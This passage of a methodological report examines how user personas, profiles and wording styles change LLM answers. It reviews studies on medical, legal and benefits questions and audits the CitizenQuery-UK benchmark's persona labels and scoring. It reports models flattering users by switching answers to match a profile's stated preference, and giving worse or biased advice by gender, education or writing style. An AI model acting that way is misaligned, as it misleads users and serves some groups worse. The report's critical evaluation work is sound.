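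That is much less than Claude Sonnet 3 lost on PubMedQA, but the questions and profiles also differed, so this doesn't prove the problem has shrunk. The accuracy results also don't compare one kind of user with another.

Newer models still bring the profile into answers where it doesn't belong. On a scale where 100 means no needless references to the profile, GPT-5.4 scored 86.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0. Telling models to consider first whether they needed the personal information helped a lot. It raised Haiku 4.5's score from 15.6 to 91.0 when the model had both a profile and records of earlier conversations.

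The effect on advice was larger and harder to remove. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the options rated useful for a particular user when it had no profile of that user, but only 34% when it had one. The useful options that models left out varied with the user's gender, age and physical health. The same instruction to reflect first raised Haiku 4.5's coverage with a profile only from 31% to 39%, still far below its 83% without one.

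*DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied the reasons models give for their advice, using 422 open-ended questions that people had judged unrelated to the asker's traits. A model labelled each step of an answer by the value behind it, such as preventing harm or getting a task done, and the researchers measured how much a persona changed the sequence of labels.

In all four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten types of persona changed the reasoning more than meaningless additions such as filler words and punctuation. Personas who were transgender or had a disability tended to have the largest effects, while age and education had smaller ones. These questions have no correct answer, so the results don't measure accuracy, but they show that a 2026 model still reacts to irrelevant facts about the user.

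### The asker or the odd sentence?

People don't usually say they are aspiring shipbrokers before asking a medical question. Such a sentence might lower a model's accuracy because it is distracting, whoever it describes. If so, the drops in accuracy are weak evidence of how models treat particular groups.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In the Akpinar experiments, unrelated personas did much more damage than matched ones, and many of the failed answers mentioned the mismatch. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) found that irrelevant stored preferences interfered with models' understanding of what a user wanted. Role personas can also do damage. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that telling a model it was an expert lowered its MMLU score, and that the shortest description lowered it least.

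Education does not easily explain Llama 3's results in the Poole-Dayan study. On SciQ, the model lost 21 points when given a language model's biography of a highly educated American, but none when given real biographies of highly educated people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that real and generated biographies made no systematic difference, but for Llama 3 on SciQ the difference was more than 20 points. The biographies of less educated people in the country comparison were also generated, so Llama 3's apparent bias against them may be a reaction to the generated text.

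Distraction can't easily explain Claude 3 Opus's results, though. The two Iranian askers had the same interests and very similar biographies, but the model scored 94.8% for the educated one and 69.3% for the other. It seems to have responded to education, at least in combination with nationality.

Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to separate the two causes of sycophancy. They took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and tried each with 20 different user profiles. They classed the sycophancy as a general tendency in 57.8% of cases and as specific to a profile in only 5.5%. Yet when they reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. The models tended to agree with whichever user they were given, so the presence of a profile and its content both mattered.

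A placebo like the blue front door can control for distraction, but only if it is as meaningful and as irrelevant as the persona. Filler words and punctuation, as in the experiment by Fang and colleagues, don't meet that standard, because a model can ignore them more easily than a fact about someone's life. The closest match is the same fact about somebody else. In this invented example, the question is about the boiling point of water:

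| Sentence before the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| "My neighbour left school at 18 and works in a bakery." | 86% |
| "My neighbour left school at 12 and works in a bakery." | 86% |
| "I left school at 18 and work in a bakery." | 85% |
| "I left school at 12 and work in a bakery." | 78% |

Adding any sentence lowers accuracy by about 4 points. Saying that the asker left school early lowers it by another 7, but saying the same about the neighbour has no further effect, so the effect of the asker's education is (85 − 78) − (86 − 86) = 7 points. If accuracy had also fallen by 7 points between the two descriptions of the neighbour, the words themselves would be the likely cause. An evaluator who compared only the last row with the first would attribute all 12 points to the asker's lack of education.

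Tests that use long profiles or earlier conversations also need a control for length. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes a design with a matched identity, a mismatched identity, and a long analytical conversation that contains no identity.

The remedy depends on why the person asking gets a worse answer. If mentioning the neighbour's schooling worsens the answer as much as mentioning the asker's, keeping irrelevant details out of the prompt should help everyone. If only the asker's schooling matters, the developer has to change how the model treats people who left school early, since their education may come up in the question itself.

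## What happens when only the wording of the question changes

Language models answer some wordings of a question less accurately than others, even when all the wordings mean the same thing. In most published tests, accuracy drops by a few percentage points, though for some models it has dropped by more than ten. The prompts in these tests contain no persona label, only text in a certain style.

If a model does worse on text that a generator wrote to sound like someone who left school early, the result applies to people who left school early only if they write that way.

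### Three benchmarks rewritten for 1,200 personas

Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, rewrote three existing benchmarks:

- CoQA: short-answer questions about a passage, scored by how close the answer is in meaning to a reference answer
- CosmosQA: multiple-choice questions that need common sense about a described situation
- DS-1000: data science problems to solve by writing Python code

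They chose 100 varied personas from Persona Hub and made 12 versions of each by adding one trait. The trait was a native language (Chinese, English or Spanish), a gender or sexual identity (male, female or LGBTQ+), a level of education (less than high school, high school or college) or an age (teenager, adult or elderly). This produced 1,200 personas, such as an elderly person who binge-watches soap operas.

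The generator played each persona and rephrased the text without adding information. The instructions didn't mention style, so the generator had to infer how each persona writes. A checker, also a language model, then judged whether the correct answers still followed from the new text. Truong and colleagues kept a rewritten passage if at least 75% of its questions passed.

This filter can make a persona's questions easier on average. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, for an average of 70%. If the filter removes half of the hard questions, the average rises to (90 + 90 + 50) / 3 = 76.7%. To correct for this, the researchers sorted the original questions into ten levels of difficulty and weighted each level by its share of the original benchmark, which would bring the average in this example back to 70%.

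The baseline was a rewrite by the same generator playing a person well versed in standard American English. It served as a neutral variant, separating the effect of a persona's style from the effect of rewriting in general.

### How much the scores changed

Ten open models, with 1 billion to 109 billion parameters, took the rewritten tests. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the personas averaged 20% of the baseline score on CoQA, 11% on CosmosQA and 28% on DS-1000. Measuring the gap this way exaggerates it when scores are low. For example, Qwen-3-32b's accuracy on DS-1000 fell from 18% to 12%, which is a third of its score but only six percentage points. On CosmosQA it fell from 78% to 73%, which is five percentage points but only about 6% of its score.

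Sorting 1,200 personas by score and comparing the top with the bottom would produce some gap even if the personas made no difference. Agreement between models is better evidence that they do. When one model did badly on a persona's CoQA passages, the others usually did too, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlation was 0.44 on DS-1000 and only 0.07 on CosmosQA, where the gap may be mostly due to chance and the quirks of individual models.

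Fourteen personas were in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three benchmarks. Eight of the 14 on the published list hadn't finished high school and five were elderly, although the paper's text says nine and four. Only a twelfth of the 1,200 personas have each trait, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance.

The next table compares the style of the CoQA passages:

| | Best personas | Worst personas | Standard English | Original |
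|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading grade | 11.5 | 8.1 | 11.9 | 8.8 |
| Words per sentence | 19.8 | 17.3 | 20.1 | 17.9 |
| Nouns, as a share of words | 29% | 25% | 29% | 25% |
| Hedges per passage | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Truong and colleagues suggest that training makes models favour formal, standardised writing. The personas with the best results do write much like the standard-English baseline. But that baseline has a distinct style, three grades harder to read than the original benchmark. The passages from the personas with the worst results are closer to the original on all four measures. Plain wording can therefore explain the lower scores only if the models also did worse on the original passages than on the formal rewrites.

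The CoQA passages are also roughly 250 words long, much more than most questions to a chatbot. A style that makes a fact hard to find in a long passage might do no harm in a one-line question about a bus pass.

### Is the measured loss a lower bound?

Truong and colleagues argue that the true effect of style is at least as large as the loss they measured. They reason that every passage that passed the filter still contains the necessary information, but the filter doesn't guarantee this.

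The 75% rule allows a passage to stay in the test after losing the answers to a quarter of its questions. This could lower a persona's score even if style has no effect. For example, if a model gets 80% of answerable questions right and none of the others, its score falls to 72% when a persona's passages have lost the answers to 10% of the questions and the standard-English passages have lost none. The researchers also tried removing each failed question separately and found no meaningful difference, which is reassuring, although this relies on the same kind of checker.

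The checker also makes mistakes. In a test with 77 deliberately altered answers, Gemma-3-27b accepted 13% and Qwen3-32b accepted none. The main figures use Gemma, which Truong and colleagues describe as the stricter of the two on the rewritten passages.

The two checkers disagreed on about 15% of cases, and including disputed passages made the results worse about 88% of the time. Truong and colleagues take this as support for treating the measured loss as a lower bound. But disputed passages would also lower scores if they had lost information, and any similar passages that got through the filter would make the measured loss too large. Agreement between the tested models doesn't rule this out, since a fact missing from the shared passages would affect them all.

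A rewrite can lose details from the original question, as one published example shows. In the original, a neighbour's daughter called Nicole is in Shanghai. The rewrite leaves out her name, changes Shanghai to China, and replaces "last October", when she bought the house next door, with "a while back".

The filter could also make the loss look too small, if it removed the most unusual styles and those were the hardest for the models. Because the error could go in either direction, the measured loss is an estimate, not a lower bound. To improve it, people could read a random sample of the passages that models got right in standard English and wrong in a persona's style, and count how many no longer contained the answer in that style.

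### Health questions in eight styles

A good answer might need to match the asker's style as well as be correct. *Evaluating Health Question Answering Under Readability-Controlled Style Perturbations* (Rahman and Lybarger, 2025) scored answers on both. Its benchmark, SPQA, contains 350 health questions from Reddit and GPT-4o's rewrites of them in eight styles. Ten models answered the originals and the rewrites, and GPT-4o graded the answers against an expert's answer to the original question.

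On a scale from 0 to 100, answers to the original questions averaged 58 for correctness, 46 for completeness and 65 for how well they suited the style of the question. The table gives the average loss across the ten models, calculated from the published results:

| Style of question | Correctness | Completeness | Fit of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Layperson | 2.3 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
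| Middle school | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| High school | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Elementary school | 3.6 | 2.1 | 7.0 |
| Formal | 5.2 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Graduate | 5.8 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| Domain expert | 7.6 | 6.8 | 10.7 |

The models didn't adapt well. Answers to elementary-school questions suited their askers less than answers to the original questions did, and answers to expert questions suited theirs least. Accuracy and fit tended to fall together, so there is no sign that models gave up accuracy for a better fit. However, one judge model gave all the scores at once, so a poor impression of the style could have lowered its score for correctness. Its scores correlated with those of medical students at only 0.36, compared with 0.47 among the students themselves.

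SPQA has no neutral variant. The informal style is the closest to one, because Reddit posts are already informal, and it lowered correctness by 2 points. If GPT-4o's rewriting alone accounts for that drop, layperson wording lowers correctness by almost nothing more, elementary-school wording by less than 2 points more, and expert wording by 5 or 6.

Some of the remaining loss may come from missing content. Health informatics students checked 120 rewrites and found that 87% fully preserved the meaning and most of the rest partly preserved it. In one published example, a 364-word question was only 96 words long in its elementary-school version. An answer to the short version could easily miss points that the expert had covered.

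Models did best on formal text in the experiment by Truong and colleagues and worst on it in this one, so neither plain nor formal wording is harder for models in general. Formal wording can also make models more likely to accept false claims. Live Science reports that they accepted false medical claims about 9% of the time in casual language and 46% of the time in formal clinical language, such as a hospital discharge note. A discharge note also implies that a doctor wrote it, so the apparent source changed along with the wording.

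### Patients' messages, with doctors as a check

Much smaller changes can affect medical advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took about 200 patient cases, mostly Reddit posts, and made nine altered versions of each. One version changed the patient's gender, one removed it, and the other seven changed only the wording or format. For a message about a rash, the colourful version opened with "Oh god", and the uncertain version added "I think" and "maybe".

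Four models, including GPT-4, answered each version three times. Llama-3-8B, one of the four, then extracted whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or have something like a test or a referral. The researchers subtracted the noise floor, and the table shows what remained for advice about managing at home, in percentage points:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
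|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed the extra patients wrongly told to stay at home. Gourabathina and colleagues describe the result as general brittleness and don't claim that any one style reliably shifts advice in one direction. In a separate test on 1,333 cases, presented as written summaries or simulated conversations, each formatting change lowered diagnostic accuracy by 5 to 9 points.

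A patient who says they think they have a rash tells the doctor something slightly different from one who says they are sure. Comparing models with people can show whether such changes should matter. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students judged similar messages, and none saw two versions of the same case. Changes in gender and style affected the models' advice more than the students'.

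In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with ten physicians and five other models. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. But only two of the four datasets included changes of tone, so some of these drops may come from comparing different cases.

A second analysis avoids that problem. It includes only cases where most physicians gave the same advice for both versions, and it compares accuracy on the two versions of each case. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2 points, Qwen2.5-32B 13.0, GPT-4o 3.6, Llama-3.3-70B 3.5 and MedGemma-27B 1.3. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but comparing them with the models isn't fair, because the researchers selected cases on which physicians were stable.

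The selection is still a good way to check the rewrites because it relies on people who know which details matter. An evaluator could do the same for bus passes by having different benefits advisers answer the original and rewritten questions. Even then, a rewrite can change something else without changing a yes-or-no answer.

### Tests from 2026 that found little

All the models in these experiments are at least a year old. *Sense and Sensitivity* dates from September 2026, but its models come from 2024 and 2025. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six frontier models judged how urgently patients needed care. Putting the cases in patients' own language made no difference when the models had to answer with a single letter, but it lowered their scores by 3.1 points when they could answer in free text. A multiple-choice test might therefore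 miss an effect that users would experience.

In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) replaced medical terms with everyday words. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points across four small models, and GPT-4.1-nano's didn't fall. With 300 questions per model, the test was too small to rule out a loss of a few points. The rewording also changed only vocabulary, whereas the personas in the earlier experiments changed sentence structure, tone and length as well.

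### Text that real people wrote

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used real people's writing rather than generated text. The researchers took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots from PRISM, a public dataset that records each person's traits. They placed each conversation ahead of the same questions about medicine, the law, politics, government benefits and salaries. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered yes or no, or suggested a salary.

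In some of these areas, the answers differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance. For the medical and legal topics, the researchers had chosen the questions each model was least certain about, where a slight influence has the most effect.

The consistent differences were small, with the largest salary gap just over $400. For the yes-or-no questions, the gender and ethnicity charts extend to about 0.1 in log odds, which is at most about 2.5 percentage points. Some of the differences would still matter in a public service. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for a benefit, although the question gave all the relevant facts and gender was not one of them.

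Despite the paper's title, the way people talk may not be the cause, because the participants chose their own topics and some may have said who they were. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so a difference between Black and White users could reflect where they live or what they discussed. Kearney and colleagues controlled for the type of conversation but not for its content.

Truong and colleagues tried to keep the content the same, but a model wrote the text, so their design can show that style matters but not whom it affects. Kearney and colleagues used text written by members of each group. Their design can show a difference between groups, but because the content also varied, it can't show that style causes the difference.

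### From a wording effect to a claim about a group

The missing step is evidence of how often each group writes in the style that causes trouble. If a feature of the wording lowers accuracy by *d* points, and it appears in a share *a* of one group's questions and a share *b* of another's, the gap it causes between the groups is

*d* × (*a* − *b*).

Suppose typing errors lower a model's score by 6 points and appear in 30% of questions from people with little schooling and 20% of questions from everyone else. They would then create a gap of 6 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.6 points between the groups. A test that put typing errors in every question from the first group and none from the second would show a gap of 6 points, ten times the actual gap. In the prompts that Bassignana and colleagues collected, greetings and similar phrases were only 2 percentage points more common among lower-class participants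 than among upper-class ones. Even if a greeting lowered the score by 10 points, it would account for a gap of only 0.2 points between the classes.

The formula assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a feature does the same harm in both groups' questions. In *The Medium is the Message*, adding spaces led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Features also occur together; for example, a person who makes typing errors may write shorter questions too.

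Some of the styles in these experiments are unlikely to match any group. Gourabathina and colleagues link typing errors and extra spaces to patients who are less comfortable with technology or have limited English. But their program inserted or replaced letters at random, producing words like "somekthing", and scattered spaces and line breaks through the text. People still learning English make different mistakes, such as leaving out an article or choosing the wrong preposition. The results show that the models are sensitive to damaged text, but not how much worse the advice would be for those patients.

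Truong and colleagues say that their personas aren't meant to represent how real groups write, and that the results concern the assumptions models make about language. Their finding about education is therefore that ten models did worse on text that another model wrote in the persona of someone who hadn't finished high school. That is a good reason to collect questions from people who didn't finish high school, but it isn't an estimate of how well the models serve them.

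To get that estimate, the evaluator needs questions that people from both groups wrote for the same task. If the model does worse for one group, the evaluator can restate every question in one plain style, as in a persona-recovery test, and retest the model. If the gap closes, the wording was probably the cause. If it remains, the groups are probably supplying different facts or asking for different things, and a model that handled every style perfectly would still serve one group worse.

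## An audit of the persona labels in CitizenQuery-UK

CitizenQuery-UK is a public benchmark of 22,066 questions about British government services, such as benefits, tax and driving licences. The Open Data Institute, a research organisation in London, released it in February 2026. Each question has an expected answer and a persona label. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, write that the personas make it possible to measure how well models "adapt to unique situations and circumstances". The published results don't support that claim, although the benchmark is useful for checking facts.

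### How the researchers built it

Majithia and colleagues downloaded 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the UK government's website, and gave their text to the model Qwen 2.5 72B-Instruct. For each question, the model chose a persona, wrote something that person might ask, and answered it using only the text provided. The researchers report generating nine questions per page, about 25,000 in all, before removing faulty ones. They split the public questions into three sets and kept another set private.

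The benchmark has several strengths. Its answers come from official text, and each row links to its source, so anyone can check an answer. The questions cover all 16 topics on the gov.uk home page. The researchers drew on posts from Reddit and other public forums to make the questions sound natural. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 questions and answers twice, which led to changes in the generator's instructions.

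The prompt in the paper's appendix asks for four questions at a time, which is hard to reconcile with nine questions per page, so it may not be the exact version that produced every question.

### Scores for 11 models

Scoring starts with a small classifier that looks for answers in which the model declined to help, and sets them aside. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then breaks each remaining answer into short claims and judges which of them the expected answer supports. If the expected answer contains *K* facts, and the model makes *C* claims of which *S* are supported, the score is

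precision = *S* / *C*

recall = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For example, if the expected answer has 8 facts and the model makes 10 claims, 6 of them supported, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1@K is 0.67.

Seven models answered the 7,355 questions in the first public set, and the four ChatGPT models answered samples of 500. These are the results when the prompt contained no example answers:

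| Model | Mean F1@K | Median F1@K | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.923 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.829 | 0.923 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.810 | 0.960 | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.797 | 0.933 | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.787 | 0.938 | 7.5 |
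| ChatGPT 4o | 0.786 | 0.927 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 5.7 |

"Extra claims" is the average of *C* − *K*. The models declined to answer at most 1.4% of the questions. Adding three example answers to the prompt lowered the mean score for six models and raised it for the other five.

All the medians are higher than the means, because most answers scored well and some scored very badly. ChatGPT 5.2's figures are about what we would see if 15% of its answers scored zero and the rest scored 0.956. The low scores could be spread evenly across askers or concentrated among certain ones, such as people in Scotland. Majithia and colleagues report no results by persona, so we can't tell from the paper.

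Results by region would be especially useful. In one of the mistakes listed by the Open Data Institute, Qwen3 32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, which it isn't. The fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that several models made the same kind of error, presenting the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

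### Eight questions per combination of traits

The paper lists five age groups, five levels of education, three levels of digital literacy, three professions, three levels of household income and four regions. That makes 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 2,700 combinations:

| Set | Questions | Average per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 22,066 | 8.2 |
| First public set | 7,355 | 2.7 |
| ChatGPT samples | 500 | 0.2 |

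The generator also chose a gender from four options, which makes 10,800 combinations, with about two questions for each in the full benchmark. Even ignoring gender, a sample of 500 questions can include at most 500 of the 2,700 combinations, so it can't show how a model treats, say, older people in Wales with low digital literacy.

Comparisons on a single trait need far fewer questions. If the first public set were split evenly between the three levels of digital literacy, each level would have about 2,450 questions. Given how much the scores varied, the margin of error on the difference between two levels would be between 0.01 and 0.02. For a sample of 500 questions, it would be about 0.07.

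The generator picked the personas itself, so they are unlikely to be evenly split across age groups and regions. CitizenQuery-UK reports the number of questions on each topic, but not the number for each age group or region. A planned grid of askers, like those described earlier, would have fixed these numbers in advance.

The bigger problem is that the generator chose each persona to suit the text. Majithia and colleagues mention that a question about parenting wouldn't go to a minor. This makes individual rows more believable but mixes the effect of the persona with that of the topic, as in the earlier example of Gwen and Carys. The benchmark also doesn't have several personas ask the same question, so nobody can compare them directly. Comparing questions that came from the same page would help a little, though even those could ask for different facts.

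### An employer under 18

The generator's prompt calls for "a realistic citizen question that your chosen persona would ask", but some of its rules for every persona work against this. One is "Use simple, clear language. Avoid jargon." The prompt doesn't limit this rule to the answers, so it may well have made the questions sound alike too.

Two other rules could remove differences in substance. The generator had to avoid personal data, which might stop it mentioning an asker's circumstances. It also had to ask only about definite information and avoid words like "might" and "could". People who don't know what they're entitled to often ask what they might be able to get, so the second rule could exclude some of the questions that are hardest for a chatbot to answer.

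One of the three sample rows in the paper is labelled as coming from a girl under 18. She needs to give an employee a tax refund, can't afford it, and asks, "How do I apply for financial help from HMRC?" (HMRC is the tax authority.) Nothing in her question suggests her age, and the expected answer contains nothing meant for a young employer. The label is possible, since someone under 18 can run a business, but it could be changed to "over 65" without changing the question or the answer.

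In the second sample row, a man aged 46 to 65 asks how to book a driving theory test, and again the question shows no sign of his age. In the third, a woman asks how to find out whether her council offers pest control in Wales. If her label also says Wales, one of her traits does appear in the question. The location matters because the official page, *Report a pest problem*, covers only England and Wales.

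Three rows are too few to estimate how common each case is. A persona-recovery test on a few hundred rows would give an estimate, if the reader compared questions on the same topic.

The generator's prompt contained better examples. In one of the four, the asker is 15 years and 9 months old and wants to know whether they can start learning to drive at 16. The age is in the question, and the answer depends on it. The four examples average about 200 characters, while the finished questions average 120, so the generator may have left out much of the background that people give in forum posts.

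Two trials of GOV.UK Chat, the government's chatbot, now provide a good source of real questions to compare with those in CitizenQuery-UK. More than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Even a small sample, with personal details removed, would show whether CitizenQuery-UK's questions are too tidy or too complete.

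### Did the tested models see the labels?

CitizenQuery-UK isn't clear about whether the tested models are told who is asking. In its formal description of the test, the model receives only the question. But the appendix contains a template for the tested models that includes the asker's age, gender, education, job, digital literacy, region and income, along with an instruction to adapt the answer to these details.

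What the scores mean depends heavily on whether the models were given the persona labels. If they were given only the question, nothing in ChatGPT 5.2's input showed that the employer was under 18, so her persona couldn't have affected its answer. If they were also given the labels, they could have adapted their answers, but the paper has no matching run without labels for comparison.

The prompts may also have included the labels in only some of the runs. Majithia and colleagues tested each model once with a basic prompt and once with three example answers, and the template in the appendix contains three examples. If they used that template only for the second run, they added the examples and the labels together, and either could have caused a change in the scores.

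A model that learned from these examples would learn to ignore the persona labels, despite the instruction to adapt. All three examples also appear in the generator's prompt, without personas. In the template they have labels, such as one for a man with a low income who works in retail, but the answers are the same except for one deleted "Yes".

The Open Data Institute says it is releasing the code as well as the data, and the code should show which prompt each run used. Until someone has checked, it would be a mistake to describe the scores as evidence of how models respond to personas.

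### What one expected answer can reward

The generator wrote each expected answer for the persona it had chosen, so the scoring can reward a model for adapting its answer to that persona in some ways. For example, a model that gives the English rule will lose marks if the expected answer gives the Welsh one.

However, this works only if the model knows where the person lives. Suppose someone in Cardiff asks, "Can I get a free bus pass yet?", without saying where they live, and the expected answer has four facts about the Welsh scheme. If the model sees only the question, there are at least four things it could do:

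| Answer | Claims | Supported | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes Wales | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Gives the rules for Wales and England | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Assumes England | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks where the person lives | 0 | 0 | None, or 0 |

A model gets the highest score for a lucky guess and no credit for asking where the person lives. Yet the Open Data Institute itself criticises Qwen3 32B for not asking a charity about its legal form before giving it a tax deadline. The Government Digital Service added clarifying questions to its chatbot after the first trial because some people's questions were too ambiguous to answer.

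F1@K can also miss an omission. Recall depends on how many supported claims the model makes, not on which of the expected facts they cover. For example, if an expected answer has five facts, one of which is that people can apply at a council office, a model could leave out the office and split another fact into two claims. It would still have five supported claims and a perfect score, even if the asker never goes online and needs to know about the office.

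If each fact could support only one claim, the highest possible score would be 2*K* / (*K* + *C*). Claude 4.5 Haiku made 16.6 more claims per answer than the expected answers contained, so an expected answer would need about 57 facts for a score of 0.87 to be possible. But the expected answers average only 499 characters. The judge model must often have accepted several claims based on one fact, or accepted claims that the expected answer didn't contain. Majithia and colleagues checked 100 outputs from different stages of the scoring and found that the judge mostly agreed with people, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

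The expected answers can also be wrong or incomplete. The one for the young employer says that she needs a Government Gateway account and that her payments to HMRC should be up to date. It omits a point from the official page, *Apply for financial help for an employee tax refund*, which explains that employers normally take the refund off their next payment to HMRC and apply for help only if that doesn't cover it. A new employer would probably need this information most, but a strict judge would mark it as unsupported if a model included it. The expected answer also garbles the official timings, saying that refunds take up to three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" with bank details. The page may have changed since the generator used it, so anyone reusing the benchmark should check the answers against the current site.

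F1@K doesn't measure some kinds of adaptation, such as whether the language suits the asker or whether the explanation is clear. It also gives no credit for a helpful step that the expected answer leaves out, and the generator could include only steps from the text it was given.

An earlier version of the project tried to grade persona fit directly. *OpenGovCorpus*, a 2025 workshop paper by Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, used about 7,500 questions and a "persona-aware Metadata Grader". The abstract reports mismatches between answers and personas that text-similarity measures had missed. That is a good reason to grade persona fit separately, but the abstract doesn't explain what counted as a mismatch or how often mismatches occurred. The 2026 evaluation doesn't include the grader.

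### A test that could answer the question

A small experiment with questions from CitizenQuery-UK could show whether a persona label changes a model's answers. Digital literacy is a good trait to start with because it should affect how someone applies but not what they are entitled to.

The evaluator would choose 500 questions from across the 16 topics, none of which mention the asker's skills or devices. For half of the questions, the official guidance should offer a way to act without the internet, such as a phone number or a paper form. The other half should need only a fact, such as the date a tax return is due, so the answer should be the same for everyone.

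Next, someone would use the current official page to write a checklist for each question, listing the facts every asker needs and, for the first half, the offline route. This avoids the main weakness of F1@K, because a missing fact counts as missing no matter how many other claims the model makes.

The model would get each question in four versions, labelled "Digital literacy: low", "Digital literacy: medium", "Digital literacy: high" or not labelled at all. The rest of the prompt, including any instruction to adapt to the user, would be the same in all four, with no other persona labels. Collecting three answers to each version of the 500 questions would take 500 × 4 × 3 = 6,000 calls for each model, made in mixed order and each in a fresh conversation.

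A judge model would mark the answers against the checklist without seeing the labels, and a person would check a sample of its marks. The judge should count refusals as answers with no correct facts and also report them separately. The invented percentages below show how the evaluator could interpret the results. The offline figures cover only the 250 questions with an offline route.

| Interpretation | Facts correct: no label | High | Low | Offline route given: no label | High | Low |
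|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 85 | 85 | 85 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Harm | 85 | 85 | 76 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Adaptation and harm | 85 | 85 | 76 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Any label does harm | 85 | 79 | 79 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| No effect | 85 | 85 | 84 | 30 | 31 | 31 |

A single overall score would be most likely to hide the pattern in the third row, where the model tells more people with low digital literacy how to apply offline but also gets more of the facts wrong. In the fourth row, accuracy falls whichever label is used, so the cause is probably the extra line in the prompt and not the asker's digital literacy. Results for "medium" should usually fall between those for "low" and "high", so results outside that range are suspicious.

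The evaluator would average the scores of the three answers to each version of a question and use the paired tests described earlier, with an equivalence margin of perhaps 3 percentage points. Suppose a model gets a different result on 9.5% of questions when it answers them a second time. If the label has no effect, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would extend about 1.3 points either side of the estimate. That is narrow enough to support a claim that the label has no important effect on accuracy.

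The interval would be wider if the label helped with some questions and hurt with others, and the evaluator might then need more than 500 questions.
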